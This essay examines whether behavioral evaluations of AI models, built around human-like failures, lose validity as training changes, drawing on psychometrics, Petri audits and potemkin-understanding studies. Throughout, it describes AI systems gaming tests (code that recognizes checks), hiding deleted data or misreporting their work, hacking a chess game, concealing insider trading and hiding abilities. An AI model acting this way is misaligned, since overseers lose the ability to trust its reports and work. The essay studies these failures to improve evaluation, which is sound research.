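# Do behavioral evaluations built around human-like failures lose validity as AI training changes?

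## What behavioral evaluations measure and what they assume about failure

A behavioral evaluation is a test that judges an AI model by what it says and does, without looking inside it. Developers run these tests before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and governments and independent auditors run them too. Some tests measure ability, such as skill at mathematics, while others measure conduct, such as whether a model lies to its users, flatters them, cheats on its assignments or helps with crimes. If a model rarely behaves badly in a test, people take that as a reason to trust it outside the test.

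Trusting a model because of its test results requires an assumption about how models fail. Most behavioral evaluations look for failures that people recognize from other people. This was reasonable when models learned almost entirely from human text and human feedback, but it may be less reasonable now that a growing share of their training comes from other sources.

### How a model learns

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this text records the products of human thinking, such as political arguments and mathematical reasoning. A model that predicts it well has picked up much of how people reason and make mistakes.

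Everything after that is post-training. In the older method, people supply most of the training signal by writing good answers for the model to imitate and by marking the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict those ratings. Reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behavior a grader scores highly, then trains the main model to give answers that people would probably rate highly. The usual worry about this method is that raters who enjoy agreement may teach the model to flatter.

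In reinforcement learning with automatic graders, a program replaces the human rater. It runs the model's code against a set of checks, or compares the model's final answer with a known solution, and returns a score. The model attempts each task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well, even if no one demonstrated the method or would find it natural.

In self-play, the model produces its own opponents or tasks, so people no longer choose what it practices on. Chess and Go programs learned this way before language models did. Model-written data also replaces human input when one model writes the text that another learns from, invents its tasks or grades its answers. The second model can pick up human habits this way, because the first learned from people, but it can also pick up quirks that no person has.

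### Fixed tests and automated audits

A fixed test uses the same questions for every model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a typical one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers draw 500 questions from a mathematical set and 500 from a medical one. The tested model answers each question, and a language model acting as judge marks the answer correct, incorrect or erroneous (a refusal, or off topic). A model then writes a rebuttal arguing against the first answer, and the judge grades the tested model's reply. Since everything except the tested model stays the same, a difference in scores should come from that model.

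Small design choices still affect the results. The protocol follows an older benchmark, SycEval, which reported a gap between rebuttals that come before the model has answered and rebuttals that come after. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval's templates and found that most of this gap depended on whether the rebuttal named a particular answer. Moving an instruction about output format also changed how often models gave in. Such details can change which of two models looks more sycophantic.

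An audit is more open-ended. In the automated version, an investigator model invents situations, a target model responds without being told they are invented, and a judge model scores the result. One widely used tool is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation describes over 170 short scenario descriptions, called seeds. From a one-paragraph seed, the investigator (called the "auditor" in Petri) makes up a user, drafts the target's instructions, simulates the results of the target's tool calls and continues the conversation for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions. In its guide to *Interpreting Results*, Meridian Labs advises users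 to compare runs instead of relying on the absolute scores, because judges are not perfectly calibrated across dimensions.

Anthropic reports using Petri audits in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Its audit of a later model, Mythos Preview, ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the notes in *Automated Behavioral Audit*.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

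Consider a hypothetical example of an ordinary deployment decision. In 2024 a software company writes a test of whether a coding agent, a model that edits and runs code on its own, reports its work honestly. The agent gets 200 programming tasks, 40 of which are impossible because a required file is missing or two requirements conflict. After each task the agent writes a short report, and a judge model compares it with the log of what the agent did. A report counts as false if it claims a success that the log contradicts. The 2024 agent, trained mainly on human demonstrations and ratings, writes false reports on 10 of the 40 impossible tasks. In 2026 the company runs the same test on a new agent, trained heavily by reinforcement learning with automatic graders, and finds a false report on one impossible task. The company now wants to let this agent change live software without anyone reading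 the logs.

Many psychologists would object to asking whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," wrote Cronbach and Meehl (1955) in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The same score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. It takes little justification to conclude that the new agent wrote one false report, but a lot to conclude that it is honest about its work, because honesty is a construct, Cronbach and Meehl's term for an attribute that testers infer from the way many observations fit together.

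Their example was a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation alone needs no interpretation. But a tester who calls the test a measure of anxiety must also predict other results, such as that scores will rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and have little to do with social class. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment, and the tester has to find out which.

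Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, included the respondent in his definition of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that a score depends on the items, the context and who is responding, so whether its meaning carries over to another population is always an empirical question. A company that gives an unchanged test to a new model may therefore no longer be justified in drawing the same conclusion. Lin (2027) makes the same point in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models: "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean." Some theorists instead treat validity as a property of the instrument, a dispute that Hathcoat (2013) sets out in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*. Under either view, an instrument that works on one kind of respondent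 needs checking on another.

The most practical version comes from Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*: write out the chain of steps from performance to decision, and check what each step assumes. For the company, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. The judge marked the reports correctly.
2. The forty impossible tasks resemble the impossible tasks the agent will meet at work.
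3. An agent that admits failure on such tasks is also truthful about other things, such as skipped checks or deleted data.
4. It stays truthful when nobody reads the logs.

More tasks and a better judge would strengthen the first two steps but would do very little to support the inference from admitted failures to truthfulness in general.

Two other problems look similar. One is saturation, in which nearly every model scores close to the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Harder tasks usually fix this. When Anthropic evaluated its model Mythos 5.1 on a test of running influence campaigns, a "helpful-only" variant scored within the range tied to one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

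The other is contamination, which happens when a model was trained on the test data and can do well from memory. Messick describes the classroom equivalent, a reading passage that some pupils already know, which inflates their scores. Contamination undermines the inference from the scores, so strictly it is one way of losing validity, but new test items fix it. The company could write 200 new tasks, make them hard and keep them secret, and still draw the wrong conclusion about the agent's honesty.

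### Where human patterns enter

Human expectations first enter an evaluation through its questions. Researchers often give models questionnaires and dilemmas written for people. Lin reports that some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and that some models' moral preferences reverse when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)". A person would answer this way only if they were joking or not reading the questions, so tests written for people had no need to guard against it.

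A well-known early set of questions written for models, from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), has a related problem. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, an independent critique, describes the part on advanced AI risks, which has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including desire for power, wealth and survival. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. One question has the model choose between saying that human input is crucial and saying that it should start checking its own code alone today. The second answer counts as power-seeking. The method works only if a power-seeking model would admit to seeking power on a questionnaire, as an indiscreet person might. Many of the wrong answers to the self-awareness questions described human traits, such as a love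 of spicy food, and the critique found that it was hard to get models to choose them even on request.

The critique compared the two sets of questions, which should have given similar results. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, they differed by 23 percentage points on average. On desire for power, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. This last gap may be unreliable, because the critique also found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking category and does not make clear whether the comparison corrected for them. The human-written questions were not obviously better, since a judge model rated their quality 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones. Even close agreement between the sets would not have shown how a model acts when offered real power, because both record only a model's answers about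 itself.

Human expectations also shape the categories of failure. The default list in Petri's *Scorer*, from an earlier version of the tool, includes familiar vices such as deception, sycophancy, blackmail, emotional manipulation and self-serving bias. It also includes failures with no close human counterpart, such as broken tool syntax and getting stuck in loops, and a catch-all for "bizarre" behavior. But the catch-all helps only when the conversation looks bizarre, so it can miss non-human failures that look normal.

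Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) draws the scenarios behind those categories from real incidents, safety research and talks with colleagues, and deliberately includes behaviors that may only matter for future models. The developers test drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily and so show whether a scenario can elicit misbehavior at all. This is a sensible way to discard ineffective scenarios, but it probably also favors scenarios that suit the way older models failed.

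The judge flags what looks wrong by standards it learned largely from human text. Petri's documentation advises users who add their own categories to read a sample of transcripts and check that the scores match their expectations. This will expose a judge that misreads its instructions, but not a failure that looks normal to both the judge and the human reader. In the company's test, a report that omits the one fact a manager would want to know still gets full marks if every sentence in it is true.

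### Looking human and failing like a human

"Human-like" can mean that people would easily recognize a model's failure, for example that anyone who reads the transcript would call it a lie. It can also mean that the failure occurs alongside the same other failures as it would in a person.

Cronbach and Meehl give a good example of how much a test can depend on those companions. Researchers developed one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, by studying hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among professional actors. High scores also predicted dropping out of high school and, in nurses, being unafraid of mental patients. One description can hardly cover all of these groups, yet clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed every one because they had a rough theory of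 what sort of person scores high. Such a test is worth having because it supports predictions about conduct that nobody has tested. But the connections behind those predictions are facts about people, and the questionnaire doesn't guarantee that they hold for respondents that aren't people.

Evaluations rely on one behavior predicting others, since no set of scenarios covers everything a model will do. A manager who catches an employee lying about finished work starts to wonder about the expense claims, while one who sees an employee admit to 39 out of 40 failures worries less. Evaluators make both inferences about models, and sometimes the expected behaviors do occur together. In the *Petri 2.0* comparison, xAI's Grok 4 took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned, much as a person with something to hide would. But Lin's list of threats to validity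 includes the possibility that a model's description of itself will not predict its behavior on tasks that should draw on the same trait.

It was at least plausible to interpret the 2024 coding agent's false reports in human terms. They may have resembled those of an embarrassed junior programmer, who also overstates success in other situations. If so, a drop in false reports would have suggested that the agent was overstating success less in those situations too. The 2026 agent could have reached its better score differently. Suppose one of its automatic graders compared reports with logs, which taught the agent to make the two match. Another grader, which only counted passed checks, could have taught it to write code that recognizes the checks and returns the expected answers. The agent would then log that all checks passed and accurately report this. A programmer who read the code would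 recognize the cheating at once, but the company relies on honest reports being a sign of honest work when it stops reading the logs, and here they would not be. RL may instead have preserved that link and made the agent more honest than its predecessor, but the test result would be one false report in forty in either case.

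## Listing the failures an evaluation can detect

Before deciding whether the new coding agent is honest, the company can list the ways an agent might go wrong and mark which of them would change the count of false reports. This shows which failures the test can detect and which the company only assumes are absent. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out this logic in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* for tests of understanding, where people agree on the right answers more readily than they do about honesty.

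### How an exam can work on people and fail on models

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam works with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake.

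The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels every possible example valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct. H is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and M is the set that models might hold. A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly in full only by holding the correct interpretation. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any question would allow a person with some incorrect interpretation to answer all the rest correctly.

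Suppose the concept is prime numbers, there are only four questions to ask, and people misunderstand primes in only three ways:

| Interpretation | Is 1 prime? | Is 2 prime? | Is 7 prime? | Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes | yes | no |
| "Prime" means "odd" | yes (wrong) | no (wrong) | yes | yes (wrong) |
| 1 counts as a prime | yes (wrong) | yes | yes | no |
| Even numbers are never prime | no | no (wrong) | yes | no |
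| A non-human misunderstanding | no | yes | no (wrong) | no |

The questions about 1 and 2 form a keystone. People with any of the three human misunderstandings get at least one of these questions wrong, and if the examiner dropped either question, people with one of the misunderstandings would pass. Asking people about 7 and 9 as well would not detect any more of these misunderstandings.

It is hard to imagine a person who knows that 1 isn't prime and 2 is, but gets 7 wrong. A model with the interpretation in the last row does this and still passes the keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

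Their main result is that a keystone for people is a valid test for models if M equals H. Equality isn't necessary, though, as long as every wrong interpretation in M leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. The test would still work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings. It can also work for misunderstandings that people don't have. A model that answered "no" to all four questions would have an interpretation that probably no student has, and the question about 2 would still reveal the error.

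A test can therefore stay valid despite some very strange failures, but this weaker condition is hard to check. Teachers know H from years of marking, while nobody has comparable experience of M, which may change with every new model. Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 sets of answers, 15 of which contain a mistake, and the keystone catches 12 of those 15. With 20 questions and a keystone of five, 32,767 faulty sets would pass. Testers can rule out nearly all of these for people from experience with students, but they need some other reason to rule them out for a model.

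### Correct definitions and faulty use

Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkins in real models, using definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

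The classification rate of 0.55 means wrong answers on about 28% of the examples. A model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 1. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

To address the objection that a sensible teacher wouldn't rely on a definition alone, the researchers simulated larger keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions about the same concept.

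A second, automated procedure starts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answers a question correctly, it has to write five related questions, answer them and, in a separate query, grade its own answers. It also has to write and grade slightly wrong answers, so that it can't pass by approving everything. Each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, but this figure is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected. The researchers call the rate a lower bound because it leaves out cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But it also includes one-off grading slips, which people make too.

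In a related check, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 1 equals guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03. Yet o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the automated procedure, at 0.66 against 0.46. The two models differ in more than their training, so the cause is unclear. Still, a tester who measured only incoherence would have seen a large improvement and might have concluded that the newer model understood the concepts better.

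Critics have also challenged the argument's assumptions about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often pass exams by memorizing definitions, and that the experiment had no human baseline. It also says that doubling inflates the numbers, but its corrected table halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. The point about people is a good one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. So H is messier than the framework assumes, and a definition may not be a keystone even for people.

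Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples and did not give people the same tasks. We therefore can't tell from their experiment how much wider the gap between defining a concept and using it is in models than in people. The experiment does show that, in the seven models tested, a correct definition was poor evidence of correct use.

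All seven models are now obsolete, and there seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is about judging definitions rather than producing them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 74.6% of correct definitions, the next best 37.8%, and one version of GPT-5.2 only 16.3%. Most of the rejections were plain mistakes, but another version of GPT-5.2 reasoned accurately and applied too strict a standard. Models can evidently still be much better at one task involving a definition than at another.

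### Whether models fail where people expect

People who use a model make similar inferences informally when they look at a few of its answers and guess how it would do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses across 79 tasks. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight real models.

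GPT-4 fitted expectations best, with a score of 0.569, for users who would rely on a model once they were 50% confident in it. It came last, at 0.379, for users who required 99% confidence. But the best model at that threshold, the much smaller Alpaca, scored only 0.392, so I would not put much weight on the ranking.

The individual cases are more convincing. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about which positions soccer players held after swapping, then failed a nearly identical question with different starting positions. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would also get the second question right.

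Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can do worse in use. One model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it all their calculus, including the kind it can't do, while nobody gives the first model any calculus. People seem prone to this mistake. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports experiments in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

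Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. On average, the models did worse on questions that people considered harder. But they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including low ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The later models rarely declined to answer and instead gave plausible wrong answers, which human checkers often accepted. The study left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques, so its results are weak evidence about current systems.

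Failures on easy tasks have become rarer since then, but they haven't disappeared. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models the 544 simple prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, which come in groups of four variants of the same task. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. A test with one attempt per question would miss most of this unreliability. These rates don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong during development. It is also unclear how much the models' inconsistency differs from people's. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they weren't asked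 to do each task sixteen times.

Other recent studies differ on how well the difficulty people have with a question still predicts model failure. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had judged the results easier to predict. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and 46 models struggled with many of the same everyday questions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which were right 90% and 87% of the time compared with 71% for people, matched the human pattern less closely. This may be partly because accurate models make fewer errors to compare.

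Models and people can fail on different word puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the Dutch puzzle items that all three human judgments had missed, according to *The Shared Word* (2026). *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily. Reasoning models may also call for caution. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the length of its reasoning tracked how hard people found a problem more closely, but predicted the model's own failures less well.

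Models also differ in which mistakes they make. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' mistakes with nationwide error rates on South Korea's college entrance exam and finds that how closely the two match depends on the model's family and capability. On the commonsense traps in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), several weaker open-weight models tended to fail on the same items, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern of the 12 models tested. Evaluators can therefore start from a list of failures drawn up for one model, but they need to check it against the next.

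### What the honesty test would miss

The same reasoning applies to conduct, although honesty has no answer key. The company's 40 impossible tasks work as a keystone if every kind of dishonest agent that training might produce would write a false report on at least one of them. Here are some candidates:

| What the agent does | Effect on the count of false reports | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
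| Claims success although the log records a failed check | Rises | The existing test |
| Writes code that recognizes the checks, then truthfully reports that they passed | None | Reading the code, or running checks the agent hasn't seen |
| Deletes data along the way and leaves this out of the report | None | Looking for omissions as well as contradictions |
| Drops one of two conflicting requirements and reports the task as done | Depends on the judge | Comparing the report with the original request |
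| Reports failure on every task, whatever happened | Falls to zero | The reports on the 160 possible tasks |
| Misreports one impossible task in a hundred | Usually none | Many more tasks |
| Reports accurately on short tasks but loses track during long ones | None, if the test tasks are short | Tasks as long as the real ones |

With a human employee, the company might worry less about the hidden deletions, because a person who conceals damage will probably also exaggerate at least once in 40 chances. Nobody has shown that the same is true of the agent.

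Reporting failure on every task resembles answering "no" to every question about primes. Hardly any employee would do it, but an agent could learn to if training punished only false claims of success, and it would get a perfect score. The company would notice if it looked at the 160 tasks that can be completed, which it already has but leaves out of its count.

An evaluation can miss a rare failure because it has too few tasks. An agent that misreports one impossible task in a hundred has about a two-in-three chance of completing 40 impossible tasks without a false report. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the failure more likely to appear.

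The last row involves no dishonesty. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that frontier models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks measured. It predicts that AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An evaluator who lists only the things a dishonest employee might do will leave out such accidents. It helps to go through the measurement step by step instead, and ask at each step how the work could go wrong without changing the result. For example, an action might be missing from the log, or the judge might not see part of the work. The list will still be incomplete, but it will depend less on what people usually do.

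### Seeing a schemer who isn't there

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and see a human motive in behavior that has a more ordinary explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a model to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of grammar. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

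Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that studies of scheming have relied too much on anecdotes, lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described results in language that assumes models have beliefs and intentions. One study counted how often models hacked a chess game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad chess. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when told to. This was taken as evidence that models might hide their abilities, but it is equally good evidence that they follow instructions.

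They suggest a control for experiments in which a model receives conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of problems and shutting itself down. Experimenters would keep the conflict but change the scenario. For example, they could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the wavering probably has little to do with avoiding shutdown.

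There are reasonable replies, some of them in the paper itself. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They accept that reinforcement learning with a badly specified reward can produce unwanted behavior, and that models learn from text full of human schemes. They also acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every study. Some of the researchers they criticize made only modest claims. The team that observed a model conceal insider trading called its single case an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. An existence proof is a good reason to add a failure to the list. And if an agent deletes a customer's data, its motive doesn't change the customer's loss.

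The motive matters when the company wants to predict what else the agent will do. The 2024 agent may have written its ten false reports to look good, or it may have misread its own logs. The company should expect different other failures in each case, and it can begin to tell the two apart with the data it has. An agent that misreads logs should also report failure on some of the 160 tasks it completed, while an agent that exaggerates should make nearly all its mistakes in its own favor.

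## Testing whether scores mean the same thing across people and models

To tell whether an agent misreads its logs or exaggerates, the company has to look at how the agent's mistakes on different tasks correlate. Psychologists do something similar when they give a questionnaire to a new group. Two groups can get the same score for different reasons, so psychologists check for measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. This is a stricter requirement than a keystone has to meet, because a keystone only needs to detect wrong interpretations, not make scores comparable.

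### The one-factor model

The simplest way to describe how a test relates to a trait is an equation for each item, meaning each question or task:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait, such as conscientiousness, can't be observed directly, and testers usually express it in standard deviations above or below the average. The intercept is the expected score for an average respondent. The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. Error covers everything else that affects the score, such as misreading the question.

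Suppose people rate the statement "I check my work before handing it in" from 1 to 5, with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5. Someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness should score about 4. Now suppose that models have the same loading but an intercept of 4, because training taught all of them to describe themselves as careful. An average model would also score 4, which would make it look exceptionally conscientious on the human scale. We could still use the scores to compare two models with each other. But if the loading were zero in models, the item would not measure their conscientiousness at all, however sensible their answers looked.

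Psychologists usually check invariance in three steps, each of which includes the ones above it:

| Level | What must match in the two groups | What testers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which trait | Whether the trait has roughly the same shape in both |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things, such as cheating |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

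*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses a still stronger definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. Among respondents with the same level of the trait, the whole distribution of answers must be the same in every group. If it isn't, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently across groups.

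When the company compares ten false reports with one, it is comparing averages, so it needs equal intercepts as well as equal loadings across its 2024 and 2026 agents.

### Personality questionnaires given to models

Most of the evidence about people and models comes from personality questionnaires, which are useful here because psychologists know in detail how people answer them.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to that item and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's (loadings of 0.60 and 0.25). The researchers had to drop 18 other items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each one every time. This is a weak test on its own, since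 100 runs of one model differ only by chance and there is little reason to expect that variation to reflect five human traits. But the researchers report that they also found no invariance when they gave the model different personas to create more variety.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent. They used a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Agreeing with some items indicates more of a trait ("I worry about things"), while agreeing with others indicates less of it ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first kind and disagrees with the second, so across people the average answers to the two kinds should correlate negatively. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people but +0.68 in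 models, so models that rated one kind highly tended to rate the other highly too.

In Meyer and colleagues' model of responding, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, this share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Earlier studies had described the problem as a bias towards agreeing, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards disagreeing.

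Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, would have missed this. It measures how consistent the answers to a test's items are, and testers usually take values near 1 as a good sign. Models reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments whose items were nearly all worded in the same direction, since a model that agrees with everything answers such items consistently. On balanced instruments, alpha fell to about zero. The same pattern held for behavioral tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a balanced design varies which label the risky option carries.

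More capable models were less biased. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the average bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary models (including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude), and 0.09 for the average person. The gap between models and people may well keep shrinking.

The company's count of false reports has the same flaw as a questionnaire with no reversed items, because the honest answer on all 40 impossible tasks is "I failed". The 160 tasks the agent can complete would serve as the reversed items.

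Reversed items don't correct for a drift towards socially desirable answers, because denying worry and claiming to stay calm both sound good. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews a study by Salecha and colleagues, who found that this drift moved models' scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations and grew with capability. If training moves all models by about the same amount, it changes the intercepts but not the loadings. Testers could then still rank the models, but not compare their scores with people's.

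Some models come closer to the human pattern. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes versions of Qwen and Llama trained to answer in line with given trait values. On 60 items not used in training, the similarity between the models' loadings and people's averaged about 0.80, where 1 means an identical pattern. This is a partial match, since Contreras treats 0.95 as the threshold for equivalence. Training can therefore bring a model closer to the human structure, and presumably can also take it further away, so a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

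### Whether scores predict conduct

Even a questionnaire with the right structure is of little use to an evaluator if the answers don't predict what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

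The test scores related to each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on racism tended to score higher on sexism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict how the models behaved in the tasks. Correlations between scores and behavior were weakly positive at best, and they were negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with phrases like "warm and generous spirit", wording that can count against women in hiring.

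Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" sets off a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This would be a non-human failure, because the studies they cite find that people's scores on these tests are linked to their conduct. However, Jung and colleagues used only one task for each attitude and scored the letters by counting words from a dictionary, so some of the mismatch between the models' test scores and behavior may come from the tasks.

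The questions may also be at fault, since models might be able to describe themselves accurately but not in terms invented for people. Contreras tested this with 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times. Contreras found five traits in the answers, which were responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The traits replicated when Contreras split the data in half, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

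Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, had three judge models rate all of them, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. People and judge models agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words than the rest.

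With 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is imprecise. Disagreement among the human raters also meant that the highest correlation Contreras could have found was between 0.55 and 0.78. But the observed 0.09 and the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.18, are both far below 0.55.

Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have thought it worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, so the result needs to be replicated.

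Both studies compare what models say about themselves with what they do. Audits mostly rely instead on conduct in one situation predicting conduct in another. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 AI models and fitted a statistical model related to the one-factor model. In it, each item has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong respondents from weak ones. Three traits explained 77% of the variation between the AI models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and what they called contextual harm.

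Models' answers to safety questions have some structure, but they don't reflect a single trait called safety. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests ranked models almost identically, and both correlated negatively with a third that rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging all three would count one tendency twice and then partly cancel it. Rivera and colleagues warn that they estimated item difficulties from this particular set of models and that future models will need new estimates.

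### Whether to drop human tests

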